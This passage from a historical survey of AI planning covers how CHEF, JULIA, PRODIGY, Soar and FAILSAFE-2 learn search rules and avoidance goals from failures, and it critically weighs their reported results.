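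In a real kitchen, CHEF's rules could misidentify the cause of a failure or miss it entirely. If the broccoli went soggy only because it cooked for too long, CHEF would still find beef and broccoli in the same pan, apply its two rules and attribute the sogginess to the liquid. Its repair would make the problem worse, because the broccoli cooks for three minutes in the original recipe and three and a half in the repaired one. If the broccoli was soggy because it had been frozen, and the dish contained no meat or other source of liquid, CHEF might have no explanation and therefore no way to find a TOP.

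None of Hammond's runs could expose a mistake like this, because the simulator's rules are true by definition. The runs show that the method works when the planner has a correct account of the causes. They don't show how often it would choose the wrong repair if that account were mistaken, or whether it would detect the error.

Some of the simulator's mistakes would be particularly hard to notice. A very hot wok, for example, might boil off 4.8 teaspoons of liquid (about 24 millilitres) before the liquid harmed the broccoli. The original recipe would then have been fine, and CHEF's simulator would have reported a problem that didn't exist. CHEF would cook its meat and vegetables separately for no reason, but because the broccoli would come out crisp every time, CHEF would never have a failure to explain.

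## What CHEF keeps after a failure and when it acts on it, 1986 to 1990

When a repaired recipe passes the simulator, CHEF stores the recipe and builds a *failure predictor* so that it won't repeat the mistake. The predictor, called a demon in Hammond's program, links a combination of features to the memory of the failure. If the repair would work in other recipes too, CHEF stores it separately as a critic.

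Hammond (1986), in *Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation of Failures*, calls this approach "anticipate and avoid". He contrasts it with the "create and debug" approach of existing planners, which build a plan first and deal with problems as they come up. His thesis counts HACKER among these planners, which is a little unfair, because HACKER's critics also catch known bugs before a new program runs. But HACKER applies its critics to a program it has already drafted, while CHEF uses its warning earlier, to decide which old recipe to start from.

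### The recipe and its label

CHEF stores the repaired beef and broccoli as an ordinary recipe, keeping every ingredient and cooking time instead of replacing specifics with variables as STRIPS did. Hammond saw no benefit in variables, because adapting a specific recipe is no harder than adapting a generalized one, and the specific recipe is ready to use if someone asks for the same dish again.

CHEF generalizes the index instead. It files the recipe under both beef and meat, and under both broccoli and vegetable, so that it can still find the recipe when a request calls for a different meat.

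CHEF also labels the recipe with the failure it avoids. The label names the TOP that CHEF used for the repair and gives the soggy broccoli as an example. CHEF has to attach the label during the repair, because a cook reading the finished recipe would see that the broccoli goes into the pan alone but couldn't work out why.

CHEF stores the recipe in memory according to both the goals and the label. The memory is a *discrimination net*, a tree in which each branch narrows the choice by one more feature. The most important features come first. For a repaired recipe, these are the type of dish and the failure avoided, followed by the ingredients and tastes.

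### Deciding what to blame

The label is useful only if CHEF can predict the same failure from a new request. To build a predictor, CHEF traces its explanation of the failure back to features of the original request, then generalizes each feature as far as the rules in the explanation allow.

Under the rule for beef, any meat gives off liquid when stir-fried, so CHEF replaces "beef" with "meat". The rule for broccoli covers only crisp vegetables. "Broccoli" would be too narrow and "vegetable" too broad, so CHEF links the predictor to "vegetable" and adds a test for a crisp texture. The last feature is that the dish is a stir-fry. The failed recipe also contained garlic and sugar, but CHEF leaves them out of the predictor because they play no part in the explanation. CHEF can therefore learn from one failure, whereas a program that compared examples would need several dishes to rule out the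 garlic.

When a request comes in, CHEF tests for each feature, and each one present sends a marker to the memory of the failure. The memory becomes active only when all the markers have arrived. Without this rule, CHEF would predict soggy vegetables every time someone asked for beef.

CHEF also builds a second predictor for the same failure. Beef is only one possible source of the liquid, so this predictor links crisp vegetables with liquid seasonings. With it, CHEF predicted the failure when a user asked for broccoli with soy sauce and no meat. CHEF started from the beef and broccoli recipe, took out the beef, and fried the broccoli before adding the sauce.

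The strawberry soufflé that fell because of the fruit's juice produced a similar pair of predictors. One covers any fruit in a soufflé, and the other covers any liquid seasoning, which for CHEF includes the cherry liqueur kirsch. When CHEF later had to make a kirsch soufflé, the second predictor led it to the strawberry recipe with its extra egg white. The extra egg white suited the new dish fairly well, since the tablespoon of kirsch added only slightly more liquid than the strawberries had.

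Sometimes the cause is something the user never mentioned. In a spicy beef dish, CHEF added salt while the beef was frying, and the salt dried out the meat. CHEF had added the salt to bring out the taste of the hot pepper, so it traced the failure to the request for pepper in a meat dish, which it can recognize in advance.

These triggers are narrow, but they leave out the simulator's condition that the meat must fry for more than two minutes. The predictor cannot test for time because it runs before CHEF has chosen a recipe, when there are no cooking times yet. It would fire even for a dish in which the beef needed only a minute of frying.

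### Chicken with snow peas

The lesson came into use when a user asked for a stir-fry with chicken and snow peas. Chicken is a meat and snow peas are crisp, so all the markers arrived. CHEF then added an *avoidance goal* to the request, which is the goal of avoiding this kind of failure. It now had four goals, ranked in this order:

1. Make a stir-fry.
2. Avoid the failure that made the broccoli soggy.
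3. Include chicken.
4. Include snow peas.

CHEF searches its memory by taking the goals in order. It found stir-fries, including one that avoids the failure. No such recipe used chicken, so CHEF matched on meat instead, and on vegetables instead of snow peas. This search retrieved beef and broccoli. CHEF replaced the beef with chicken and the broccoli with snow peas but kept the order of the cooking, so the snow peas fry for three minutes and come out of the pan before the chicken goes in.

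Why should avoiding a failure count for more than having the right ingredients? Hammond answers with an imagined memory of three stir-fries.

| Recipe in memory | Ingredients to swap | Result after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken with green beans | One | Soggy snow peas |
| Shrimp with snow peas | One | Soggy snow peas |
| Beef with broccoli, repaired | Two | Crisp snow peas |

The chicken and shrimp recipes need fewer changes, but both cook everything together. This works in the originals because green beans do not go soggy in liquid and shrimp does not release much. Substituting the missing ingredient in either recipe brings back the sogginess. CHEF's MODIFIER can exchange ingredients easily, but it is not designed to reorder the cooking steps to prevent a failure that CHEF has only predicted. CHEF therefore does better to start from a recipe with the right structure, even if the ingredients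 are wrong.

The argument is convincing, though it is unclear which recipe was the rival. Hammond writes in one place that CHEF actually had a recipe for chicken with green beans, but his list of starting recipes doesn't include one. Elsewhere he says that without the warning, CHEF would have chosen the recipe for chicken with peanuts.

When several recipes avoid the same failure, CHEF chooses between them by their ingredients. When it was next asked for chicken and broccoli, it started from its new chicken and snow peas recipe rather than its beef and broccoli recipe.

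Without the predictor, filing the repaired recipe directly under "meat" and "crisp vegetable" would not work. The chicken recipe would still share more features with the request, and nothing would mark the combination of meat and crisp vegetable as more important than the rest. A lesser problem is that a failure can have many causes, and the recipe would need an entry for each.

### Repairs that CHEF can use elsewhere

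CHEF does not always have a repaired recipe of the right type. After making greasy duck dumplings, it learned that duck is fatty and added a step to the recipe to clean off the fat. A user then asked for a pasta dish with duck. CHEF predicted the problem, but the only recipe that avoided it was for dumplings. Because CHEF ranks the type of dish, and nothing else, above an avoidance goal, it took a pasta recipe with pork, called Ants Climb a Tree, and put duck in it.

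Here CHEF needed the repair without the rest of the dumpling recipe. It had stored the repair, cleaning the fat off the duck after boning it, as a critic under "duck". CHEF applied the critic while adapting the pasta recipe, before the first simulation, and the dish did not come out greasy.

CHEF turns a repair into a critic only if it passes two tests. First, a single ingredient must have caused the failure, because CHEF files each critic under one ingredient. Second, the repair must be simple enough to transfer to other recipes, which depends on the strategy that produced it. Removing an unwanted feature, such as fat, or reordering two steps works in most recipes, but splitting one step into several depends on the particular steps in the recipe.

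The beef and broccoli repair fails both tests, because two ingredients together cause the problem and the repair splits a step. CHEF also doesn't need a critic for it, because the beef and broccoli predictor fires only for stir-fries, and CHEF already has a repaired stir-fry recipe. The duck predictor can fire for any type of dish, including types for which CHEF has no repaired recipe.

CHEF starts with some critics that apply whenever their conditions hold, such as one for boning chicken before chopping it. Learned critics have a further restriction. The one for duck fat acts only when CHEF has predicted grease and the recipe it found does not already deal with it. Otherwise CHEF might remove the fat twice.

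CHEF can also undo a critic's changes. When it adapted the duck dumpling recipe for chicken, it removed the duck and the step for cleaning off its fat.

### The record, and three mistakes of reuse

Hammond's count of twenty-one new recipes is uncertain. His summary describes only twenty. He gives the number as twenty-one again in the appendix that prints the recipes, but they take up twenty pages there. In another chapter he mentions a final set of forty, including the ten that CHEF started with.

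Eight of the twenty dishes he describes failed at first.

| Dish | What went wrong | Repair | Later dishes that drew on the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef and broccoli | Soggy broccoli | Cook the broccoli separately | Chicken with snow peas, broccoli with soy sauce, chicken with broccoli |
| Strawberry soufflé | It fell | Add egg white | Raspberry soufflé, kirsch soufflé |
| Duck dumplings | Too greasy | Clean off the fat | Duck pasta |
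| Stir-fried fish | Taste of iodine | Marinate in rice wine | Stir-fried shrimp, shrimp with green pepper |
| Stir-fried shrimp | Too slippery to shell after marinating | Shell the shrimp first | Shrimp with green pepper, shrimp with peanuts |
| Spicy beef | Salt dried out the meat | Add the salt after cooking | Spicy chicken |
| Fish with peanuts | Iodine taste returned, then the texture suffered | Replace some of the wine with ginger | Shrimp with peanuts |
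| Chocolate soufflé | Too dry | Use less egg white | None |

CHEF predicted a problem and avoided it in nine of the other twelve dishes. The remaining three (chicken dumplings, beef pasta and a broccoli soufflé) involved neither a failure nor a prediction.

CHEF succeeded nine times out of nine on requests that Hammond picked, some because they would cause a new problem and others to test what CHEF had learned from the earlier ones. The runs show that the lessons worked on cases chosen to suit them, but not how often a lesson would help with requests in no special order. All the cooking also took place in the simulator. Hammond's account of the record has no comparison with the failure memory switched off, so nobody can tell how many of the nine dishes would have failed without it.

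CHEF also made mistakes by reusing what it had learned. Three of the eight failures happened in dishes it had built from a repaired recipe.

CHEF's original vanilla soufflé used five egg whites, and its strawberry version added a sixth to balance the strawberries' juice. When CHEF had to make a chocolate soufflé and knew only about strawberry soufflés, it kept all six egg whites. Cocoa adds no juice, so the soufflé came out dry, and CHEF went back to five.

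The extra egg white came from the nearest recipe, and no predictor had triggered it. In the chicken dumplings, CHEF removed the leftover step, probably because the step belonged to a critic stored under duck and was dropped along with the duck. The sixth egg white, by contrast, was only a quantity in a list. The strawberry recipe still had a label naming the failure it avoided, so CHEF had the information to question the egg white, but the MODIFIER evidently did not use it.

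CHEF detected the mistake because too much egg white spoils a soufflé. A leftover precaution with no bad effect would have stayed in the recipe and passed into every dish made from it. Later researchers, working with much larger memories, faced the broader problem of retrieving the wrong case.

The shrimp dish failed for a related reason. CHEF correctly predicted that stir-fried shrimp would taste of iodine, as the fish had, so it started from the fish recipe with its marinade. Fish have no shells, so CHEF had to add a step to shell the shrimp, but it placed the step after the marinade, when the shrimp were too slippery to handle. Acting on the prediction led to a problem that CHEF had not met before.

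Fish with peanuts needed three repairs, counting the wine marinade it inherited from the fish recipe. The marinade suited a dish without salt, which CHEF could not detect until it added salt for the peanuts.

### A warning instead of a goal: JULIA

CHEF adds the avoidance goal whenever the markers arrive, without checking whether the predicted failure really applies. Kolodner's *Capitalizing on Failure Through Case-Based Inference* (1987) describes a more cautious use of old mistakes. Her group at the Georgia Institute of Technology was then developing JULIA, a program that plans meals interactively for a caterer. In JULIA's method, remembering a failed case is a warning to check the current one.

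Her main illustration is a quarrel between two sisters over an orange, the kind of problem that an earlier program called MEDIATOR handled. The problem solver assumes that both sisters want to eat the orange and suggests cutting it in half. This fails because one sister wants the peel for a cake. The solver then gives the fruit to one and the peel to the other. It stores the failed and successful attempts as two linked cases, and adds a diagnosis to the failed one that the solver had treated the orange as a whole when it should have considered the parts.

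Later, two people want the same avocado, and the solver retrieves the failed attempt. It checks whether an avocado also has parts with different uses, and whether these would better explain what each person wants, rather than concluding that one of them wants the stone. Kolodner adds in a footnote that the answer may be no, since people rarely plant avocado seeds. The solver can then return to its usual assumption that both want to eat it.

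The stored diagnosis limits how useful the check can be. If the solver had recorded only that it guessed a sister's goal wrongly, it could only look for some other goal connected with avocados. With the fuller diagnosis, it looks at the parts.

A warning can also change the order in which the solver works. In another example, while trying to classify the dispute between Panama and the United States over the Canal Zone, the solver retrieves a failed attempt to settle the dispute over the Sinai. It had treated that dispute as one about land and proposed dividing the Sinai down the middle, which both Israel and Egypt refused. The solver had made its mistake at an earlier step, when it failed to work out that Israel wanted security and Egypt wanted national integrity. Under Kolodner's procedure, the solver should therefore work out what Panama and the United States each want before it classifies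 their dispute.

This method takes more effort at the moment of use than CHEF's, which does its causal analysis in advance, but it lets the solver dismiss a warning that doesn't fit. Such a check might have helped CHEF with beef that needs only a minute in the pan. It would not have prevented the dry chocolate soufflé, where CHEF had no memory of a failure to check and copied a repaired recipe. Kolodner's procedure has a similar gap, because a solver that remembers only the successful version of a case goes straight to that solution and gets no warning.

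### Do avoidance goals amount to dislikes?

CHEF's predictors and critics are task strategies in their trigger and duration, because they have narrow triggers and no effect between requests. CHEF adds an avoidance goal to the goal list for one request, and the next request starts with a new list.

CHEF's goal of avoiding soggy broccoli serves a goal it already had, making a stir-fry with crisp broccoli, just as the traveller's goal of not missing his ride serves an earlier goal. This may not be obvious, because a planner that collects goals of the form "avoid this" might seem to be acquiring dislikes.

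The broccoli soufflé is a good test of whether CHEF had acquired a preference against soft broccoli, because in a soufflé its goal is for the broccoli to be soft. Such a preference would have produced a warning or an attempt to keep the broccoli crisp, and Hammond reports neither. CHEF adapted its pepper soufflé and added the broccoli, and the conditions that trigger the stir-fry predictor were absent.

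The best evidence that CHEF's failure lessons became preferences is how it ranks its goals. It puts avoiding past failures ahead of every ingredient and taste the user asked for, both when it files a recipe and when it searches for one. This has a large effect on its cooking, since twelve of the twenty new dishes descend from a recipe that had once failed. Two copies of CHEF with different histories of failure could give the same customer noticeably different versions of the same dish.

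But the ranking determines which old plan CHEF starts from, and the user's ingredients still go into the dish, so the customer who wanted chicken and snow peas got both. As with the steel and glass building, Hammond ranked the goals by how hard each is to add to an old plan. Changing beef to chicken is easy and reorganizing the cooking is hard, so avoiding the failure comes first. Every avoidance goal starts with the same rank and keeps it, even if CHEF has met the failure several times.

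CHEF's behavior across the twelve dishes is closer to a habit. It keeps reusing methods that fixed earlier failures, whatever dish the customer orders.

The runs only partly test whether avoiding a failure takes priority over CHEF's other goals. In the duck pasta run, CHEF ranked the type of dish above the avoidance goal and made the pasta. No request forced a choice between avoiding a failure and including an ingredient. If one had, CHEF would presumably have cooked the dish and failed, since none of its modules can reject a request.

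CHEF would have more trouble with a request for a stir-fry with soft broccoli. The predictor tests whether the vegetable is crisp when it goes into the pan, but not how the diner wants it to come out. The predictor would probably fire, and CHEF would look for a recipe that keeps the broccoli crisp. The lesson would then work against the task, but the cause would be a missing condition, as with the traveller who never checks a bag.

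Another mechanism is closer to a disposition that builds up with experience. When CHEF decides which of two old ingredients is more like a new one, it normally compares taste first, then texture, size and colour. If any features have been involved in failures, it compares those first, starting with the one linked to the most failures. This bias grows with each failure and applies even to dishes unrelated to the one that failed.

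In Hammond's example, CHEF gets a request for shrimp when its memory holds one recipe for red fish and another for crawfish. It once had trouble with crawfish because it tried to remove the shells after marinating. It therefore compares texture before taste, finds that shrimp also have shells, and chooses the crawfish recipe because it already includes shelling. If the failure had left CHEF with a preference against shells, it would have chosen the red fish recipe. The example may be an illustration rather than an actual run, since no crawfish dish appears in Hammond's list.

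## Explanation-based learning of search rules from failure, 1986 to 1994

CHEF widened "beef" to "meat" in a failure predictor because a rule in its explanation covered any kind of meat. In the same years, other researchers turned this step into a general procedure, *explanation-based learning* (EBL). The program proves why a single example turned out as it did and keeps only the conditions that the proof used. Several planners used EBL to learn how to search for plans, and much of what they learned came from failed attempts. Their designers called some of the resulting rules "preferences".

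### Learning a rule from one example

The procedure has four inputs, according to Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*:

- The *target concept* (Mitchell and colleagues say "goal concept") is what the program has to learn to recognize. Its definition uses terms that are hard to check directly.
- The *training example* is one instance of the concept.
- The *domain theory* is the set of rules and facts from which the program builds its proof.
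- The *operationality criterion* limits the learned rule to terms that the program can check easily. Without this limit, the original definition would already be a correct answer and there would be nothing to learn.

In one example, the program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. By definition, x is safe to stack on y if y isn't fragile or if x is lighter than y. The training example is a red box on a blue end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, and the program also has facts about who owns each object. The domain theory says that weight is volume times density, and that an end table weighs 5 by default.

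The program first proves that the example fits the definition. The box weighs 0.1 and the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter and the stack is safe. The proof does not depend on colours or owners, so the program discards them.

The program then works out how far the remaining facts can vary. It starts from the general statement "x is safe to stack on y" and goes back through the proof, replacing each conclusion with the conditions that its rule needs. "Safe to stack" becomes "x is lighter than y", which becomes a comparison of two weights, and then a condition on volume and density. The learned rule is:

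volume(x, v) ∧ density(x, d) ∧ (v × d < 5) ∧ end-table(y) → safe-to-stack(x, y)

The rule covers anything that weighs less than 5, whatever its size. Some earlier programs only replaced the names of objects with variables, which here would have produced a rule limited to things with a volume of exactly 1. Because the proof relied on weight, the rule is still narrower than the definition and doesn't cover sturdy tables of other kinds.

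A program that learned by comparing many examples would have had to consider many simpler patterns, such as the sex of the two owners, before it tried multiplying volume by density. EBL avoids this search because the domain theory already contains the answer. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the method only makes explicit what was already implicit in the program's knowledge, but they point out that this can be hard. The rules of chess, for example, imply the best strategy, but nobody has worked it out.

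In principle, then, the program doesn't need the example. It could derive every consequence of its theory in advance, but most would never be useful, and the example directs it to one that has come up. When a program learns from a failure by EBL, the failure likewise shows it where to look, and the program derives the lesson from its theory.

DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, agreed with much of this account but thought it generalized too little and was wrong to use a fixed criterion for usable terms. They also argued for the name "explanation-based learning" over "explanation-based generalization", because a program can also use an explanation to narrow a rule that proves too broad.

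### What PRODIGY learns from its choices

Explanation-based learning (EBL) applies to a planner if the target concept is something like "a choice that will fail". Jaime Carbonell and Steven Minton designed PRODIGY at Carnegie Mellon University to study this kind of learning, and EBL was the first learning method they gave it.

PRODIGY plans backwards from its goals. According to *Integrating Planning and Learning* (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, 1995), the planner picks a goal that isn't yet true, picks an operator that would achieve it, and chooses values for the operator's variables. Any unmet preconditions of that operator become further goals. If a line of search fails, the planner backs up and tries another choice.

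*Learning Search Control Knowledge*, Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of Minton's book of the same name, lists four decisions that PRODIGY makes during a search: which point to continue from, which goal to pursue, which operator to use, and which objects to assign to the operator's variables. In a machine-shop problem that Veloso and colleagues use, the planner must make a hole in a metal part and has two twist drills, so it must choose which drill to use in the drilling operator.

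A *search control rule* guides one of these decisions. A selection rule picks an option, a rejection rule removes one, and a preference rule puts one option ahead of another. PRODIGY has all three kinds for each of the four decisions, which makes twelve types of rule.

To prove that a choice will fail, PRODIGY needs a theory of its own search as well as a theory of the task domain, such as blocks or drills. Minton and Carbonell (1987) provided both in *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules*.

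Suppose the goal is for the hand to hold block B, which is on the table. Two operators can put a block in the hand. PICK-UP lifts a block from the table, and UNSTACK lifts it off another block. If the planner chooses UNSTACK, B must first be on another block. To put it there, the hand must hold B, which is the original goal. The proof that this choice fails depends on both the operators' preconditions and the fact that the planner gives up when it returns to a goal it is already working on.

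Zito-Wolf describes four kinds of event that PRODIGY can explain, each leading to one kind of rule. The rules about blocks below are illustrations, not PRODIGY's output.

| What PRODIGY explains | Kind of rule | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A choice failed | Rejection | To hold a block that is on the table, reject UNSTACK |
| Every choice but one failed | Selection | To hold a block that is on the table, select PICK-UP |
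| A choice succeeded | Preference | To hold a clear block that is on the table, prefer PICK-UP |
| A choice undid something already achieved | Preference | When building a tower, prefer the lower goal |

Minton tested PRODIGY on several hundred problems about stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. The learned rules consistently made the planner two to three times faster, close to its speed with hand-written rules. PRODIGY also monitored its rules and dropped those that took more time to check than they saved.

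Most of the useful rules came from failed choices and from choices that undid earlier work. This seems to support Schank's view that failures teach more than successes, but Zito-Wolf found reasons for caution. PRODIGY could learn from a success only when it had solved the whole problem, while its learning from failure was less restricted. Minton also didn't report how many rules of each kind there were before the weeding, so the rules from successes may have been worse or just fewer. Oren Etzioni later offered another explanation. Proofs of success in these domains tended to be recursive, meaning that one step calls for another proof of the same kind, and EBL has trouble turning such proofs into good rules.

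The training problems also ran from easy to hard, because PRODIGY learned its best rules from simple examples. A planner that encountered failures in no particular order might have learned less.

### A rule for building towers from the bottom

HACKER's first tower problem, with the goals "A on B" and "B on C", shows how PRODIGY's method handles a choice that forces the planner to undo earlier work. If the planner starts with "A on B", it has to take A off again before the hand can pick up B, and put it back later. This order takes eight operators, counting each lift and each release, while starting with "B on C" takes four.

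In general terms, the explanation is that if x is on y and y still has to go on z, then x has to come off first. Going back through this proof removes everything that it didn't use, including the names of the blocks and whatever else is on the table. Three conditions are left:

- *If* the planner is choosing which goal to work on next,
- *and* "x on y" is one of the goals it has not yet achieved,
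- *and* "y on z" is another,
- *then* prefer "y on z" to "x on y".

The condition that both goals are still unmet matters because B would not need to be lifted if it were already on C, and the planner could put A on B at once.

According to Zito-Wolf, PRODIGY learns preferences rather than rejections from this kind of trouble because some of it is unavoidable, as in the Sussman anomaly. The first version of PRODIGY finished one goal before starting another, so either order would undo something. If it had learned to reject any goal that caused trouble when it came first, it would have rejected both goals and been unable to start.

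"Prefer" in this rule refers only to the order in which the planner tries options, not to how important each goal is. The person who set the problem asked for both goals, and PRODIGY has to achieve both. Veloso and colleagues explain that the planner accepts a plan only if the whole goal statement is true at the end. Even a rule that rejects a goal only stops the planner from working on it at that point in the search, and the goal remains part of the problem.

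All of PRODIGY's learning serves a "single metalevel goal" (Joseph, Knoblock and Minton 1995, *Planning and Learning in PRODIGY*), which is to perform better in the search for solutions. That goal applies to every task, so it is the nearest thing in the system to a standing preference. But PRODIGY's designers built it in, much as Sussman built in HACKER's avoidance of double moves, and the planner's failures don't change it.

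### Soar's impasses and chunks

"Preference" is an even more important technical term in Soar, a general problem-solving program that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s. Soar's rules place preferences in its working memory instead of choosing actions directly. A preference might mark an operator as acceptable, better than another, best, or rejected. A fixed procedure then uses the preferences to pick an operator.

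Sometimes the preferences don't single out one move. If blocks A, B and C are all on the table, a rule that makes it acceptable to move any clear block onto any other proposes six moves. With no preference among them, Soar reaches an *impasse* and sets itself a subgoal of deciding which move to make. It can then try the moves internally. If moving B onto C leads to the finished tower, Soar creates a preference for that move, which resolves the impasse.

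Soar also keeps the result as a new rule, called a *chunk*. It traces which facts in the original situation the result depended on and makes these the rule's conditions, much as EBL works back through a proof. For the tower, the chunk would be roughly that if x has to go on y, y has to go on z, and all three are clear, then moving y onto z is best. The next time, Soar makes the move without reaching an impasse. If the internal trial had shown that a move led to trouble, the chunk could have rejected that move instead.

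Mitchell and colleagues single out Soar as a system that sets its own learning tasks, since each subgoal it solves gives it something to generalize. The chunk for building a tower applies only when a problem calls for x on y and y on z. It then saves Soar from working out the same answer twice, but it doesn't give Soar a preference for towers.

However, Soar can learn bad chunks, which may reject a good option or put a bad one first. Bhatnagar and Mostow (1994) report in *On-Line Learning from Search Failures* that Soar recovers by learning further chunks that mask the effects of the bad ones, which stay in memory unchanged.

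Bhatnagar and Mostow also knew of no published general method by which Soar learned from running out of moves. Soar could do this in principle, but the chunks it learned would be either too specific to be useful or too general to be true.

### FAILSAFE-2 and learning before the dead end

Neeraj Bhatnagar and Jack Mostow were most interested in planners running out of moves. They wanted a planner to learn fast enough to help it solve the problem it was already working on, and they had three objections to using PRODIGY for this.

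Their first objection was that PRODIGY waits for a dead end or a similar failure, which may come too late. A planner that moves blocks at random and avoids only arrangements it has already seen can run for a very long time. With twenty blocks in two piles, the blocks in each pile alone can form more than three million different towers.

The second was that PRODIGY explains a failure by examining every alternative to prove that none would have worked. The third was that if a failure can recur at any depth of recursion, PRODIGY may build a separate proof for each depth and learn many rules of little use.

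Their own system, FAILSAFE-2, usually searches forwards from the starting state. It treats any of four events as a failure:

- It has no moves left that lead anywhere new.
- Its learned rules block every remaining move.
- A move undoes a goal that it has already achieved.
- It has generated ten new states without achieving its current goal.

The last of these lets it learn long before it reaches a dead end. It then explains only why the current state isn't a goal state, without trying to prove that the goal is unreachable. To do this, it uses a list of conditions that can't hold together, such as a block being on two different blocks at once.

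In one run, the goal was to put block A on block B, but the hand had put A on block D. FAILSAFE-2 attributed the failure to A being on the wrong block and traced it to the step that had put A there. It then worked back through the definition of that step to produce a *censor*, a rule that blocks a move. This censor prevents the hand from stacking x on any block other than y when the goal is to put x on y.

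This isn't strictly true, since a plan may temporarily put a block on a third one and still succeed. But the hand can always put the block on the table instead, so the censor still allows at least one solution. Bhatnagar and Mostow call such a constraint *preservable*, and they bet that most of what FAILSAFE-2 learns will be preservable. They believe PRODIGY could not learn this simple censor, because it keeps only rules it can prove.

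### Censors that are too general

The gamble sometimes fails. Later in the same run, FAILSAFE-2 had put A on B, failed to get B onto C, and backed up to the point where the hand was holding A. None of its remaining options led to a new state. The simplest explanation on its list was that A should be on B but was in the hand, so it attributed the failure to the step that picked A up. It then learned a censor against picking up a block from the table whenever the goal is to put that block on another one.

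No plan for moving a block from the table can obey this rule. The planner had actually failed because it took the goals in the wrong order, but an explanation based only on the current state could not include that cause.

FAILSAFE-2 recovers because a censor postpones a move rather than deleting it. If the planner runs out of states, or generates fifteen without achieving its current goal, it assumes that some censor is too strict. It goes back to the postponed state with the most goals already true and makes the forbidden move. If this leads to the goal, it works out the conditions under which the sequence of moves succeeded and adds them to the censor as an exception. In this run, the censor against picking up a block became a sensible rule that forbids picking up the block until its destination is clear.

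By then FAILSAFE-2 had also learned to put B on C before A on B. Its explanation was shorter than PRODIGY's would have been. Stacking B on C requires the hand to hold B, and the list of impossible combinations includes holding B while A is on it. Like PRODIGY's rule, its rule orders any two such goals, whatever the blocks are called.

FAILSAFE-2's whole run took 28 states, compared with 187 without learning. It learned eleven censors, which blocked 56 moves. It overruled nine of these blocks before it reached the goal, and only two of the nine overrulings helped. If it had guessed perfectly which censors to overrule, it would have needed 21 states.

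Bhatnagar and Mostow then trained the system on one set of problems and tested it on another. They compared it with PRODIGY running on rules from STATIC, Etzioni's program, which works out control rules before the planner attempts any problem. Each test below had 50 problems. The extra operator in the last row lets the hand grasp the second block from the top of a tower, which makes the domain recursive.

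| Domain | FAILSAFE-2 before learning | FAILSAFE-2 after learning | PRODIGY with STATIC's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 45 solved, 8,872 seconds | 50 solved, 259 seconds | 50 solved, 181 seconds |
| Scheduling | 24 solved, 23,157 seconds | 44 solved, 6,099 seconds | 44 solved, 175 seconds |
| Blocks with an extra operator | 45 solved, 6,483 seconds | 50 solved, 921 seconds | 33 solved, 14,843 seconds |

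FAILSAFE-2 clearly benefited from learning in all three domains, but it beat PRODIGY only in the recursive one. Some of its advantage there came from searching forwards, since it had solved more problems than PRODIGY before it learned anything. The comparison also doesn't test PRODIGY's own lessons from failure, because STATIC's rules came from analysis.

In a fourth domain, where a robot moves between rooms, FAILSAFE-2 learned 283 censors but hardly improved. It solved eight more problems than before and took almost sixteen times as long as PRODIGY over the set. Bhatnagar and Mostow think forward search was poorly suited to problems where the robot may have to fetch a key from a distant room.

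The results for learning within a single problem are better evidence for their main idea. In a separate blocks test, FAILSAFE-2 started every problem with no rules and discarded what it had learned when the problem ended. It still visited 2,870 states, compared with 22,672 without learning, and took less than a third of the time, because its quick explanations saved more time within each problem than they took to produce.

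The learned search rules didn't always lead to good plans. On the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a small frame, FAILSAFE-2's solutions averaged 60.1 moves, while the shortest possible solutions averaged 18.9. Bhatnagar and Mostow had aimed only to find a legal solution quickly.

### What a faulty theory does to a rule

FAILSAFE-2 deliberately omits conditions from its rules. In PRODIGY and other systems that require proof, a rule can be no better than the domain theory, and Zito-Wolf notes that PRODIGY's theory must be complete and correct.

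A proof that a plan works still holds if someone later gives the planner another operator, but a proof that a choice must fail depends on the set of operators being complete, and the learned rule doesn't list that among its conditions. PRODIGY's tower rule, for example, depends on the hand being unable to reach B while A is on top of it. If the planner were given an operator that can grasp the second block from the top, that would no longer be true, but the rule's conditions would still match and the planner would keep following it. The only harm in this case would be an unnecessary restriction on the order of the goals, but an out-of-date rejection rule could remove the only option that works.

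A wrong fact causes a different problem. The rule for safe stacking relies on the default that end tables weigh 5. It would approve stacking a box that weighs 4 on a doll's-house end table, because it checks that the lower object is an end table but not how much it weighs. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the theory could also calculate the table's weight from its volume and density, so it might prove contradictory weights for the same table.

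If the theory has a gap, the program may find no proof and learn nothing. It can accept a plausible explanation instead, but that explanation may leave out a condition that matters. The same can happen with a theory that is complete but too slow to use. A chess program can't trace an opening move to its final result, so it might reason from an approximation, such as that a king surrounded by friendly pieces is safe. Any rule it learned from the approximation would also apply in positions where the approximation is false.

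DeJong and Mooney illustrate this with a program that learns what a cup is. The program's background knowledge includes the fact that handles make suitcases easy to lift, so it classifies any light, stable, open vessel with a handle as a cup. That includes one with a suitcase handle across the top, like a small pail, which nobody could easily drink from while holding it. They propose that when such a cup fails in use, the program should re-examine its proof. It would find that the handle that makes the cup liftable also puts the drinker's hand in the way, and it could then narrow the rule at that point.

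In 1986, DeJong and Mooney knew of no system that corrected a learned rule by going back to its original explanation, which is possible only if the program still has the proof. FAILSAFE-2 corrects its censors without the original explanation. But it can discover that a censor is wrong only by violating it, which it does only after the search has stalled. An over-general censor that makes plans longer without preventing the program from finding them could therefore stay in force indefinitely.

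### Blocks on the table

After training, FAILSAFE-2 has a censor against stacking a block in the wrong place, and which places are wrong depends on the current goal. If the goal is to put A on B, the censor blocks putting A on D but allows putting it on B, and if the goal is to put A on D, it does the reverse. The censor usually leads the system to put blocks on the table in problem after problem, so an observer might mistake it for a preference for the table. Every censor that Bhatnagar and Mostow list for the blocks world refers in this way to some goal of the current problem, whereas a lasting dislike of stacking would apply without reference to a goal.

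The rules of all three systems are therefore task strategies in both trigger and object. They apply in situations defined partly by the current goals, and they change which option the planner tries. They also meet the duration criterion, because they stay in memory between problems but have no effect during that time.

A person could, in theory, change what such rules favour by redefining the target concept. Mitchell and colleagues discuss a program that learns which steps are useful in solving integrals. If its target concept were "a step on the least-effort path to a solution" instead of "a step that leads to a solution", it would learn to favour low-effort solutions on every problem. That would look more like a settled preference, but the preference would come from the definition someone gave the program, and failures would only help the program act on it.

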